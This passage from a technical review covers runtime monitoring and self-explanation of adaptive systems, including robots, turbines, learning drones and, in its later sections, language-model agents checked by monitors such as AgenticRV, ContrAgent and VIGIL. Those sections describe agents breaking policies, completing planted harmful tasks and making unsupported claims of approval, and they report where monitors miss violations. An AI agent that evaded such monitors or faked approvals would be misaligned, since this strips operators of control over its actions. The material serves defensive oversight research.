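The ordinary monitor stays at −2 after step 4. The causation monitor measures how far the current moment is from contributing to a violation, so its value rises to 1 when the charge recovers. A simpler Boolean version marks each moment only as relevant to a violation, relevant to satisfaction or irrelevant. It would mark step 4 as relevant to the violation and the others as irrelevant.

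For more complex rules, the Boolean monitor collects an "epoch", the set of basic comparisons and times that account for the verdict. In one example, a car must slow down within 5 time units whenever its speed exceeds 10. The speed passes 10 at time 20, but the car does not start slowing until time 30. An ordinary monitor detects the violation at time 25 and never changes its verdict. The epoch contains the speeds from time 20 to 25 and the accelerations from time 20 to 30. The Boolean monitor marks times 25 to 30 as relevant to the violation and then outputs "irrelevant", which shows that this episode has ended.

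Zhang and colleagues compared their monitors with an ordinary one and with one that resets after a violation. They used simulations of a Toyota fuel controller and an automatic transmission. The table gives the average monitoring time in milliseconds:

| Rule | Ordinary | Resetting | Boolean causation | Causation with distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fuel mixture never deviates much | 14.6 | 8.8 | 36.9 | 15.1 |
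| No large deviation lasts long | 26.8 | 20.2 | 50.4 | 27.4 |
| The mixture recovers soon after a large deviation | 42.0 | 45.5 | 48.4 | 81.0 |
| Engine speed is low soon after fast driving | 16.7 | 24.0 | 96.1 | 31.2 |

Simulation and monitoring together took about a second, and even the slowest monitor took less than a tenth of that time. The monitor that outputs a distance took at most about twice as long as the ordinary one. It was usually faster than the Boolean version, even though it gives more information, because it does not need to collect epochs.

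"Causation" has a weaker meaning here than in the work on MITL. An epoch comes from the structure of the formula, without testing what would have happened otherwise, and it need not be minimal. In the car example, changing only the acceleration at time 25 would repair the trace, because time 25 is within 5 time units of every speed in the epoch. The epoch still includes all the accelerations from time 20 to 30. The epoch shows when the violation occurred, but an engineer would need a contrastive explanation to find the smallest change that removes it.

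### Repairs that could not have happened

Even the smallest change to the recorded events may be physically impossible. Changing the car's acceleration at time 25 while leaving every speed as recorded breaks the laws of motion. Similarly, the edit that puts the robot on its charger at step 3 keeps the delivery at step 4, although the charger may be too far from the customer for the robot to get there by then.

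Engineers can exclude some of these edits by adding constraints. Suppose the robot is never close enough to its charger to be charging one step after its battery becomes low. "Low at step 2" is then a sufficient explanation by itself, because it rules out charging at step 3. The contrastive explanation "no charging at step 3" disappears, since no possible trace differs from the recorded one in that observation alone. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) proves that taking constraints into account never makes a classifier's sufficient explanations longer and sometimes makes them shorter.

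*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that constraints can also introduce irrelevant explanations. Suppose the robot can reach its charger in one step after all, and a lamp is always on while it charges. If the lamp was off at step 3, the robot was not charging, so "low at step 2 and lamp off at step 3" guarantees the violation even though Rule A has nothing to do with lamps. Cooper and Amgoud remove such explanations by preferring those that cover more possible cases. "Not charging" covers every case where the lamp is off and any where it is on for another reason. Finding the preferred explanations takes more computation.

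The other repair for Rule A, removing "low at step 2", could be made in several ways. The operators might lower the threshold for a low battery from 20 to 18 per cent. The charge was 19 per cent at step 2 and 16 at step 3, so the low-battery event would move to step 3, and the robot would still break the rule by delivering at step 4. Disconnecting the battery sensor would remove the event, and the monitor would detect no violation, but the robot would be no safer. Starting the shift with more charge might prevent the problem, but the planner could not choose that at step 2.

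The robot's failure to charge at step 3 is a better candidate for a cause within the robot's control, but whether it counts as a cause depends on the model. If the model describes every movement the robot is physically able to make, and the charger is close enough, some runs include charging at step 3, so the failure to charge can be a cause. If the model also includes the planner's fixed priority for deliveries, no run with the same request and low battery includes charging at that step. The priority itself then cannot be among the causes, because it is the same in every run the method compares. An engineer who suspects the priority has to change the planner in the model and check whether the robot would then have charged in time.

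## Explaining adaptations from system models and recorded history

The planner may prioritise deliveries because its developers wanted short waiting times and assumed that the battery would last. A trace of events does not contain that aim or assumption, but a system model can. The model describes how the system chooses and changes its behaviour, and it can also include the options that the system rejected.

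### Goals and the claims that favour an option

*Self-explanation in Adaptive Systems*, by Bencomo, Welsh and colleagues, explains a system's behaviour by the requirements it serves. In one example, a robot vacuum cleaner can clean a flat either at night or when nobody is at home. Cleaning at night uses cheaper electricity, but someone who gets up in the dark may trip over the robot. Cleaning an empty flat is safe but often uses expensive daytime electricity.

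A cleaning robot's goal model links the goal "clean the flat" to two options, one of which is cleaning at night, and links each option to the requirements it helps or harms. The options tie because each helps one requirement and harms the other. The designers break the tie by writing into the model an assumption, called a claim, that there is no tripping hazard. As long as the claim holds, the harm done by cleaning at night doesn't count, so the robot cleans at night.

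The designers cannot check this claim in advance, so they divide it into conditions that the robot can check while it works. The claim holds if nobody is in the room and nothing bumps into the robot. The robot treats a steady light level as meeting the first condition and no shocks on its motion sensor as meeting the second. If a light comes on, the first condition fails and so does the claim, so the robot switches to cleaning when the flat is empty.

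Suppose the owners then find that the robot costs more to run than they expected. The explanation from the model is that the robot has to avoid tripping people, and that it gave up cleaning at night because the occupants kept turning on the lights. The owners understand this but still object to the cost, so the developers change the robot to try again the following night before switching to daytime. Monitoring the original rules would not have prompted this change, because the robot had not broken any of them.

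Bencomo and colleagues summarise the idea as why = {what, how, history}. "What" is the observed behaviour, "how" is the way it served the requirements, and "history" is the series of adaptations that led to it. In *Self-explanation in adaptive systems based on runtime goal-based models*, Welsh, Bencomo and colleagues (2014) later expressed such explanations in a small formal language designed for the purpose.

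The method was also applied to GridStix, a network of sensors that predicts floods. The version on the River Ribble in England had 14 nodes powered by batteries and solar panels. The nodes can communicate by Bluetooth, which saves power, or by WiFi, whose longer range gives the data more routes to the gateway if a node fails. When the river is calm, saving power has priority. During a flood, the network uses WiFi, and the goal model records the claim that justifies this choice, which is that Bluetooth would be too risky. An engineer who wonders why the batteries are draining can find both the requirement and the claim in the model. If observations show that the claim is false, the system can re-evaluate the model and switch to another configuration.

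These explanations depend on how well the sensors represent the claims. If the headlights of passing cars brightened the flat every night, the vacuum cleaner's explanation would still give the occupants as the cause. Bencomo and colleagues also limit the method to changes that designers can foresee, or at least recognise as uncertain.

### The four steps of MAB-EX

A goal model provides the content of an explanation, but the system also has to determine when somebody needs one and how to phrase it. *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) proposes a framework for this called MAB-EX (monitor, analyse, build, explain). It is modelled on the adaptation loop, but its third step builds an explanation instead of planning a change. Engineers can also add it to systems that do not adapt.

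Their main example is a car approaching roadworks that leave room for only one direction of traffic at a time. The car registers with a controller, which tells it to stop. The driver sees a clear road and wonders why.

1. **Monitor.** The system records the car's lane and the controller's answer. In other applications it might also record sensor data, earlier commands and the user's reactions.
2. **Analyse.** The system looks for behaviour that needs explaining. Here the trigger is a car in this lane that may not enter. A question from the user can be a trigger too, as can a departure from earlier behaviour or a series of contradictory commands.
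3. **Build.** The system searches an explanation model, which connects events with the system's reactions, for causes that fit the current situation. It finds two. Another car is already coming through from the other side, and an emergency vehicle has registered there and has priority.
4. **Explain.** The system puts this result into a form that suits the recipient. A second model describes what each recipient prefers, so an engineer might receive technical details that a driver would not.

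Blumreiter and colleagues describe two kinds of explanation model. The simpler one is a tree with the observed event at the root and possible reasons below it. Each reason has a condition that the system can check and a sentence to output if the condition is true. Such trees are easy to add to an existing system, but people have to build them by hand and anticipate every event and reason. They also explain only individual states. The other kind is a set of executable scenarios, which are rules about the order of messages between the cars and the controller. Engineers can attach a reason to each rule, and the system can run the scenarios forward to answer questions about what will happen next.

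Sometimes the explanation model does not contain the behaviour. The paper's example is a self-driving car that makes an emergency manoeuvre in sudden extreme weather. The build step then fails, and the case goes to a component called Model Learning, which might use machine learning, or ask experts or other systems for an explanation, and then add the new behaviour to the model. The passengers can receive an explanation later, or the next time the behaviour occurs. This is a sensible way to deal with gaps, but it leaves people without an explanation when they are most likely to want one.

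### What a system can store about each decision

To explain an old decision, the system needs a record of what it observed and which options it had at the time. In *Temporal Models for History-Aware Explainability*, Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues store this information in a temporal graph, a network of linked records that keeps its earlier versions. The graph links each decision to the observation behind it, the available actions, the system's estimate for each action and the chosen action.

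The paper distinguishes four levels of using a system's recorded history. At the first, engineers examine the history after the run. At the second, users can query it while the system is running. At the third, people or other programs use it to guide adaptations from outside. At the fourth, the system uses it in its own decisions. The paper develops the first two levels.

Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues (2021), in *Event-driven temporal models for explanations*, applied the method to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. They simulated two drones that act as mobile phone masts and try to connect as many of 1,050 users as possible. For each situation, a drone estimates the long-term reward of each possible move, called its Q-value. At step 199 of the ninth round of training, one drone stored these estimates:

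| Move | Q-value |
|---|---|
| down | 0.245 |
| up | 0.106 |
| right | 0.044 |
| left | 0.008 |
| stay | −0.143 |

A query can show that the drone moved down because down had the highest estimate. A drone sometimes explores instead, choosing a move that looks worse in order to learn more. Exploration is then the reason for the move, and an engineer would waste time searching the surroundings for another reason.

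"When" questions work similarly, but the query searches the whole history. To find out when the drones passed users back and forth, the team searched for users who had a strong signal from one drone and, three steps later, an even stronger signal from the other. The result lists the user, the two steps and the signal strengths.

The stored estimates do not show whether a move was exploration, so the query infers that it was if another move had a higher Q-value. A random choice that happens to be the best move therefore counts as ordinary behaviour. If a drone with five moves chose at random 10 per cent of the time, the query would count only about 8 per cent of its moves as exploration. The history also doesn't show why "down" had a value of 0.245, which depends on everything the drone had learned up to then.

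### Storing less of the history

The experiment ran for ten rounds of 2,000 steps with two drones, so the full history contained 40,000 versions of the model. The team repeated it with three learning algorithms: Q-learning and SARSA, which keep their estimates in a table, and DQN, which computes them with neural networks.

To save space, the researchers placed a filter in front of the database. The filter uses complex event processing, which compares events with patterns as they arrive. The simplest patterns let through one step in every 10, 100 or 500. The table shows how this affected storage and the time needed to calculate the average number of connected users in each round. The ranges cover the three algorithms.

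| Steps stored | Versions | Size (MB) | Query time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 40,000 | 126–162 | 42–43 |
| 1 in 10 | 4,000 | 15–24 | 4.6–4.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 400 | 1.7–1.9 | 0.34–0.38 |
| 1 in 500 | 80 | 0.5–1.0 | 0.08–0.09 |

Averages from one step in 10 or 100 did not differ significantly from those of the full history, but averages from one step in 500 did. Storing every tenth step is therefore enough for studying long-term averages, but useless for finding the changes between drones, which take place within three steps. The right filter, like a monitor's observation function, depends on the question being asked.

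Another pattern stored only the steps that looked like exploration. It kept 562 versions for Q-learning, 3,195 for SARSA and 3,126 for DQN, and these were the same steps that a query over the full history selected. However, averages computed from these versions were less accurate, especially for Q-learning, which had the fewest.

The search for users who changed drones needed the full history and took between 15 minutes and more than two hours. It found 1,784 changes with Q-learning, 590 with SARSA and 82,176 with DQN. The developers had expected few changes from drones that cooperate well, so DQN's high count was a specific problem for them to investigate. DQN also connected the fewest users. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues attribute Q-learning's lead in connected users partly to its having the fewest changes, but by their own counts SARSA had the fewest, about a third as many as Q-learning.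 The history can suggest a hypothesis like this, but testing it would require changing how often the drones swap users and measuring the effect.

A developer may also want an overview of the entire run. *From a Series of (Un)fortunate Events to Global Explainability* (Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and Bencomo, 2021) summarises a Q-learning run of the same length as a graph of events. The drones chose the move with the highest estimate 36,395 times and explored 3,605 times, or about 9 per cent of the time. The developers had set them to explore 10 per cent of the time, which confirmed that this part of the system worked as intended. The number of connected users rose after 14.2 per cent of the highest-estimate moves and 13.2 per cent of the explorations, and fell after 14.0 and 15.4 per cent respectively, so the highest-estimate moves were only slightly better in the short term. The researchers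 had to define the events and possible transitions by hand, so the graph could only summarise patterns they already had in mind.

### Finding the conflict between expected and actual behaviour

People often ask for an explanation because a system did something they did not expect. *Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems* (Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey, 2026) compares what a system was expected to do with what it was perceived to do. In the paper's main example, a wind park's control system commands a turbine to operate normally, but the turbine adjusts its blades instead. The turbine has to explain this to the park.

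The method uses two models of the turbine. The park's model, M_A, has only three states: shutdown, reduced speed and normal operation. The turbine's own model, M_E, also has internal states such as acceleration and blade adjustment. Both are finite-state machines whose next state depends on the current state and the input. Three groups of assumptions complete the description:

| Group | Assumption |
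|---|---|
| Park (Γ_A) | A1: the park keeps commanding normal operation |
| Connection (Γ_C) | C1: the turbine shows only one outward state at a time |
| | C2: if the park commands normal operation, the turbine operates normally |
| Turbine (Γ_E) | E1: the wind speed is above 100 metres a second |
| | E2: the battery is above 10 per cent |
| | E3: if the wind speed is above the limit, the turbine adjusts its blades |
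| | E4: if the battery is below the limit, the turbine runs at reduced speed |

The wind limit is far higher than a real turbine would have, but the method works the same way with any number. It first writes out both machines for k steps, with a separate set of variables for each step, and joins everything into one formula:

B = M_A ∧ M_E ∧ Γ_A ∧ Γ_E ∧ Γ_C

A solver then searches for values that make B true. If it finds some, the turbine can behave as expected, and there is nothing to explain. In this case there are none, because A1 and C2 require normal operation while E1 and E3 require blade adjustment.

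The solver returns an unsatisfiable core, a set of constraints that cannot all be true together. The algorithm keeps the assumptions about the park and the connection fixed. It removes the turbine assumption in the core that has the highest weight, which engineers can set in advance, and runs the solver again. It repeats this until the formula has a solution, and the removed assumptions are the explanation. For the turbine, removing E1 is enough, so the turbine reports that the wind speed is above the limit.

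Removing E3 would also have resolved the conflict, and the turbine could then have explained its behaviour by its rule for strong winds. An operator who wants to know what is happening probably needs the first explanation, while an engineer who thinks the limit is too low needs the second. The algorithm returns only one, and the weights determine which. The paper lists A1, C2 and E3 as the core but then removes E1, which is probably a slip, because the conflict depends on both E1 and E3.

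Like contrastive explanations of a trace, these explanations identify changes that would remove a conflict. However, the greedy search does not guarantee a smallest set, because the solver may return a core that includes irrelevant assumptions and the algorithm never restores an assumption it has removed. If the core included the battery level E2 and the engineers had given it the highest weight, the algorithm would remove E2 first, find that the conflict remained, and then remove E1. The explanation would cite both the battery and the wind as causes, although the battery was fine.

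Alkhiyami and colleagues measured how the computing time grows when the turbine model becomes more detailed:

| States in the turbine's model | Steps (k) | Processor time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.22 |
| 17 | 14 | 2.42 |
| 24 | 21 | 33.38 |
| 31 | 28 | 71.52 |

Tripling the number of states and quadrupling the number of steps made the calculation about 325 times slower. Adding more systems of the same size slowed it much less. In a second example, a traffic controller tells self-driving vehicles to proceed, but one stops for a pedestrian. The calculation took 0.07 seconds with one vehicle and only 0.60 seconds with ten, because the number of steps stayed at 11.

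The researchers consider it infeasible to solve these formulas in real time, so they plan to calculate explanations for expected problems in advance and store them. This would make the answers fast but bring back the main weakness of hand-built trees, because an unexpected problem would have no stored explanation.

### How much of this exists in practice

To find out how many systems can explain themselves, Beyer and colleagues searched four scientific databases for papers published since 2000 that mention self-explanation or related terms. They had found 507 by April 2025. Two of the researchers independently assessed the titles, abstracts and keywords, which left 154 papers. After reading these in full, they kept 105.

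Only 24 of the 105 met their definition of self-explanation, even though they interpreted it generously. They conclude that most of this work remains conceptual. They list 11 of the 24 as concepts or theories, eight as architectures, and only four as technologies or use cases. One has no entry.

The survey also rates each approach from 0 (no explanation) to 5 (the system can explain all its past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour to everyone concerned). No working system went beyond Level 2, at which a system recognises by itself that its behaviour needs explaining and provides the explanation. Tailoring explanations to different groups begins at Level 3, which existed only in plans. One of these plans is MAB-EX, which the survey places at Level 4 in the text but Level 3 in the list.

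None of the 24 approaches relies mainly on logs and history. Beyer and colleagues consider recording and supplying such data passive, because users still have to work out the explanation themselves. By this standard, a database that developers must query is a useful basis for self-explanation but does not yet provide it. The 24 approaches may not cover all relevant research, because the search depended on terms such as "self-explanation" and "self-diagnosis" and could easily have missed work on explaining monitors and adaptive systems that uses other words.

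### When the model no longer fits the system

An accurate system model can become outdated within a month. Suppose the turbine has a learned controller, and further training leads it to adjust its blades at a wind speed of 80 metres a second instead of 100. When the wind reaches 90, the turbine adjusts its blades, but the old model still predicts normal operation. That prediction matches the park's expectation, so the solver finds no conflict and the method produces no explanation.

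An outdated model can also produce a false explanation. For example, the delivery robot's developers might build a tree with the reason "the robot is charging late because it is finishing a delivery" and later retrain the planner, which learns to avoid the charger at busy times. If the robot is carrying a parcel when it avoids a crowded charger, the condition in the tree is true, and the robot outputs the old reason. This is worse than no explanation, because the developers may adjust the priority for deliveries when the real problem is the queue.

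Recorded history is less vulnerable to this problem. The value of 0.245 for moving down remains the right one for explaining what the drone did at step 199, even if training later reduces it. An explanation that used the drone's current estimates could give the wrong reason for that move. The system has to save its estimates when it decides, because it may be unable to reconstruct them afterwards.

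Engineers can keep some models up to date automatically, for example with quantitative verification at runtime, which adjusts a model's probabilities as new observations arrive. But this changes only the probabilities, and a planner that has learned a new strategy may need a model with new states and transitions. The executable scenarios in MAB-EX offer a stronger solution, because engineers can also use them as the program that controls the system. The explanation model and the system then change together. This works for a controller made of explicit rules, but nobody can write a neural network's strategy as a list of such rules.

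A practical safeguard for learned components is to monitor the model itself by comparing what the system does with what the model allows. An assumption-based monitor does something similar when it outputs "out-of-model" because no permitted run fits the observations. When the system's behaviour doesn't fit the model, the system can withhold its usual explanation and prompt engineers to update the model. This check would detect that the turbine had adjusted its blades at 90 metres a second, but it would miss the robot's new reason for staying away from the charger if the old model allowed the same movements.

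Queries can also become outdated. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues warn that the structure of a long-lived history may change, so queries would have to work across versions. Their pattern for finding exploration lists the drone's five moves by name. If developers added a sixth, such as climbing, the pattern would leave out its estimate. If the drone then explored by moving east when climbing had a higher estimate, it could appear to have chosen its best move.

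## Monitoring agents built on language models

Nobody can write a complete system model of an agent built on a language model. Such an agent works towards a goal by calling tools, such as a database search or a payment service, and the language model chooses each tool and its inputs while the agent runs. If a tool returns an error, the model can produce a new plan. The agent also stores messages, results and notes, which influence the model's later choices. The agent is self-adaptive even if nobody retrains the model, because its plan and stored state change during the run. In the adaptation loop, the model does the analysis and planning, and the stored state is the shared knowledge.

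The agent affects other systems only through its tool calls. A monitor can check these calls against a formal rule, as with the delivery robot's events, and some monitors can stop a call before it takes effect.

### One tool request, from event to reaction

Ferrando designed AgenticRV to connect several monitors to one agent. The main example is an agent that responds to computer incidents. It collects diagnostics, saves a checkpoint, applies a fix that may destroy data, and sends a report outside the organisation. One monitor checks this rule at every step:

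(fix → approval within the last 6 steps and checkpoint within the last 3) and (report → no secret)

When the agent requests the fix, AgenticRV processes the request in five stages:

1. **Event.** An adapter, which is code wrapped around the tool, holds the request before the tool runs. It emits an event with an identifier, a source, a type, a time and the request's data.
2. **Projection.** AgenticRV withholds raw material such as credentials and the text of reports.
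3. **Abstraction.** For this request, "fix" becomes true and "report" false.
4. **Verdict.** Reelay, an existing temporal monitor, outputs "satisfied" or "violation". AgenticRV translates this into "permit" or "reject", so that it can combine the verdict with those of other monitors.
5. **Reaction.** A decision manager applies the operators' policy. In this example, one rejection is enough to block the request, and AgenticRV records the block as a new event.

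Each request and each successful completion counts as one step. A run might look like this:

| Step | Event | True for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | approval check completed | approval |
| 1 | diagnostics requested | nothing |
| 2 | diagnostics completed | nothing |
| 3 | checkpoint requested | nothing |
| 4 | checkpoint completed | checkpoint |
| 5 | fix requested | fix |

The approval is five steps old at step 5, so the monitor permits the fix. If the agent had collected diagnostics twice before saving the checkpoint, the approval would have been seven steps old, and the monitor would have rejected the same request. The limits are illustrative. Because they count steps rather than minutes, an approval from yesterday could still pass.

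### Attempts, completed actions and claims of approval

If AgenticRV blocks the fix, the agent's attempt stays in the audit history but does not appear in the list of completed effects. An explanation has to distinguish attempted fixes from completed ones, because an agent that requested a fix without a valid approval calls for a very different response from one that applied it.

The difference also affects how engineers should write the rule. An agent permanently violates "never request a fix without approval" with its first unapproved request, just as the delivery robot permanently violated Rule A at step 3. If the operators block every request while the verdict is "violated", the agent can never apply a fix again, even with valid approval. Reelay's rule therefore checks only whether the current request is permitted, given what has happened so far. Resetting the monitor after each rejection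 would work less well, because it could erase the record of a valid approval or of a withdrawn one.

A language model may also write that a manager has approved the fix, but AgenticRV does not treat this as evidence. "Approval" becomes true only when the application's own code has validated the approval and that step has completed. In one test, a request to send a report included a claim of approval, and the monitor still rejected it. The explanation "no approval" therefore means that the monitor received no evidence of approval, so it may confuse a manager who approved the fix by telephone.

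### Testing two monitors together

Ferrando combined Reelay with a second monitor, a short program that checks a report's destination and searches its text for a particular secret. Seven scripted sequences contained 34 tool requests, 6 of which broke a requirement.

| Active monitors | Forbidden requests carried out (of 6) | Permitted requests blocked (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 0 |
| Reelay | 2 | 0 |
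| report checker | 2 | 0 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

Reelay missed two reports, one to an unapproved destination and one containing a secret that the application had wrongly labelled as harmless. The report checker missed two fixes, one without approval and one whose approval was too old.

In another test, the agent obtained approval through one software framework and sent reports through a separate protocol. When the monitor received events only from the protocol, it blocked both permitted reports. Its observations were not sufficient in Ferrando's sense because they left out the approvals. The explanation "no earlier approval" would therefore have been wrong about the run, even though it matched the monitor's input.

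These tests show that the parts work together, but not how well they would control a real agent, because scripts chose the actions. A small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, chose the actions only in a separate example with four single runs. The overhead is low. A guarded tool call took 0.30 milliseconds without a monitor, 0.57 with one and 1.17 with eight, but the monitors in this timing test returned an answer immediately, without evaluating a rule.

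### Place, time and text in one policy

A single written policy may also need several kinds of monitor. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, describe an agent that plans military medical flights. The policy is that an aircraft with a protective medical marking may carry only medical cargo. The agent requests the marking, plans a route across the front line, changes the cargo list and then requests the crossing. The list's cargo field looks harmless, but its free text mentions ammunition. Each call is acceptable by itself, but together they break the policy.

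The method splits a policy into three parts:

- **The spatial part** concerns where aircraft may fly and where data may go. It uses one graph for both, with distances between places and links between computers. A shortest-path search can then test whether a landing site is too close to a threat, or whether a patient's record could reach a computer that should not have it.
- **The temporal part** concerns what must have happened earlier, and how recently. For example, a launch requires a recent clearance.
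- **The textual part** concerns what free text describes, such as the ammunition.

Each part outputs "satisfied", "presumably satisfied", "presumably violated" or "violated", and the combined verdict is the most severe of the three. "Presumably" means that the judgement comes from a fallible method, such as a word search. Unlike the middle values on the four-valued scale for LTLf, it does not mean that later events could change the verdict.

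The spatial part acts as a guard, a condition that makes the cargo rule apply. It should not report crossing the front line as a violation, because crossing is lawful in itself. The monitor outputs each verdict with its provenance, a list of the parts that found the violation and the parts whose guards made the rule apply. For this flight, the temporal and textual parts found the violation, and the spatial part's guard made the rule apply. An operator who doubts the verdict can check the marking, the cargo list and the aircraft's position separately.

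Kekatos and colleagues tested the method on nine forbidden and nine permitted sequences of calls. Each part alone missed seven forbidden sequences, and the best pair missed three. All three together missed one if the system blocked only definite violations, and none if it also blocked presumed violations. The full combination blocked no permitted sequences. A second set about military supplies gave the same results, but its sequences copied the structure of the first, so it adds little evidence.

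Randomly generated scenarios revealed a bug that the hand-written sequences had not. One check looked up permissions by the destination's domain and another by the partner's name, so the monitor refused all 33 permitted openings of one data link. After the correction, the monitor made no errors in 400 scenarios for each setting. Checking took about 5 microseconds per event. Only the temporal part ran on an established monitor, MonPoly. The textual part was a fixed list of words, so these results do not show how well the method handles unfamiliar wording.

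An agent can also use the provenance to adapt. In 400 simulated missions, a scripted planner tried another hospital after a spatial refusal and sought the missing permission after a temporal one. The planner broke the policy in 77 per cent of missions without the monitor and in none with it. However, the share of missions in which it delivered the patient's record fell from 100 to 85 per cent with the monitor, as the planner gave up when, and only when, it could reach no permitted hospital. The monitor hindered the agent more when Llama 3.2 3B did the planning. It refused an average of 4.6 calls per ordinary mission, although Llama had broken the policy in only one of 12 such missions without the monitor.

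### Contracts for agents

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) expresses rules as contracts. A contract has an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee that the agent must keep if the assumption holds, both written in LTLf. For example, if a company's policy service provides valid authorisations, the agent must issue refunds only within the authorised limit. The paper's monitor, ContrAgent, reports whether the assumption or the guarantee failed, so an engineer knows whether to investigate the policy service or the agent.

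They tested ContrAgent on customer-service tasks from SOPBench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model. The table gives averages over seven kinds of business, such as banks and hotels:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| no policy | 91% | 32% | none |
| policy in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| second language model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
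| contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

The contracts' main advantage is that they rarely block permitted work. On recorded runs from 23 models, they wrongly flagged fewer than 1 per cent of safe runs for 19 models and at most 4.5 per cent for the other four. They caught about 75 per cent of the unsafe runs and missed the rest mostly because no contract covered them. ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three researchers work, so an independent test would be useful.

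Contracts can also reveal violations in runs that look successful. In τ²-bench, another set of customer-service tasks, one rule forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke this rule in 97 to 99 per cent of its runs that reached the right result. Because the verdict identifies the broken rule, a manager can decide whether the agent or the rule needs to change.

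### Finding the call that broke the rule

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks agents that use "skills", which are packages of instructions and tools. In one example, an agent processes video for a self-driving car. The policy requires the agent to validate an estimate of the camera's motion before using it, but the agent validates only the final output. VIGIL translates the run and the policy into logical constraints. A solver finds that they conflict and returns an unsatisfiable core, as in the wind turbine example. The core points to one condition, which identifies the call that used the unvalidated estimate.

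On 152 recorded runs from two sets of agent tasks, VIGIL detected 69 of 72 violations and raised false alarms on 8 of 80 compliant runs. Claude Opus 4.6, which judged the same runs without formal rules, detected 48 violations and raised 5 false alarms. VIGIL took 4.38 seconds per run on average, including 0.27 seconds for the logical check. Translating the written policy with a language model took most of the rest.

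For the video agent, VIGIL's output shows which rule the agent broke, at which call, and which earlier validation was missing, but not why the model skipped that validation. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent may confuse the final check with the missing one, which is plausible but cannot be confirmed from the trace.

### What recorded runs leave out

A monitor can apply a rule about earlier events only if the record contains them. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) examines three public collections of recorded runs that researchers use to test agent safety.

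| | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs examined | 6,899 | 483 | 571 |
| Runs with an explicit approval | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Runs with real timestamps | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the five rules checked requires an approval before a certain kind of risky action, such as deleting data or sending money. Almost no approvals were on record, so the verdicts depended only on the type of action, and a list of risky tool names would have given the same results. In GPT-4o's AgentDojo runs, 70.1 per cent of those in which the agent completed a planted harmful task were flagged by at least one rule, but so were 29.3 per cent of ordinary runs.

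A rule that used information in the record, flagging a payment only if the payee did not appear in earlier account data, did better. Compared with the general rule about payments, it reduced false alarms in the banking tasks from 44 to 24 per cent, though detection also fell from 79 to 70 per cent. These false-alarm rates came from only 25 ordinary runs, but across 700 runs by many models the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

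The missing approvals also make the explanations less useful. "The agent sent money without approval" is true of every payment in AgentDojo, because the user sends only one message per run and never has a chance to approve anything. In τ-bench, customers can reply, and in 52.5 per cent of 1,980 runs they gave explicit permission before the agent changed any data. Kekatos and colleagues therefore recommend that test collections let users respond, and that they record 12 fields for each event, including the time, an approval identifier and the state before and after.

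Results also depend heavily on the rules. On R-Judge, the five general rules flagged 23.6 per cent of unsafe runs and 16.3 per cent of safe ones. Xiao and colleagues report that their contracts found 87 per cent of the unsafe runs, and that 97 per cent of their alarms were correct. They based the contracts on R-Judge's list of risks and could search the text of inputs and outputs, which probably explains much of the difference. Contracts written for one collection's categories may do worse on other collections.

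### Language models as writers of rules

Writing formal rules by hand is slow, so engineers may ask a language model to draft them. VIGIL uses Claude Opus 4.6 for this and accepts a draft only if the actions, names and values it refers to appear in the run. This check catches an invented tool name but not a change of meaning. One policy restricted bulk calendar changes, but the model left out "bulk", and VIGIL raised a false alarm when an agent moved a single appointment. The solver made no mistake, but the explanation cited a rule that nobody had intended. A rule that is too narrow is harder to notice, because VIGIL raises no alarm for the violations it misses.

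*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* by Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gives the example of a shop's agent that must confirm a customer's identity by email, or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. The formal rule requires a successful email lookup before the agent opens an order, and requires the order to belong to that customer. The second condition is sensible, although the written policy does not mention it. Taken alone, the rule would block an agent that had confirmed the customer's identity by name and postcode.

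Kamath and colleagues report that enforcing their rules raised compliance from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5. They also report that leading models can translate written policies into their rule language. The guarantee covers only the formal rules, so the written policy may still be violated if it is mistranslated.

ContrAgent adds a human check. A language model drafts a formula with gaps, and ordinary software fills the gaps from a fixed list of tests. ContrAgent then translates the formula back into English for a person to review. The reviewer can catch errors such as "any calendar change" where the original has "bulk changes". People inspected all the contracts used in the experiments, and Xiao and colleagues leave the correctness of fully automatic translation to future work.

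### Language models as writers of explanations

A language model can also turn a verdict into prose. If AgenticRV blocks the fix because the approval is too old, an accurate explanation would be "The monitor blocked the fix because the latest approval was seven steps old and the limit is six." A model might instead write "The agent applied the fix although the manager had refused approval," which reports an attempt as a completed action and an expired approval as a refusal. The model might also add that the agent wanted to save time, which no event in the trace supports, or drop the word "presumably" from a verdict based on a word search. Readers may not notice these errors because the inaccurate explanations are just as fluent.

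A fixed template is a safer way to explain a monitor's verdict than free prose. When ContrAgent blocks a call, for example, it returns a structured message with the contract's identifier, a short explanation and, where relevant, the agent's next step, such as checking the policy before issuing a refund. If operators want freer prose, software can compare its names, numbers and step references with the monitor's record. Automatically checking whether a stated reason is justified is much harder, so the prose should link to the rule and the events behind the verdict.

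## What studies with people show

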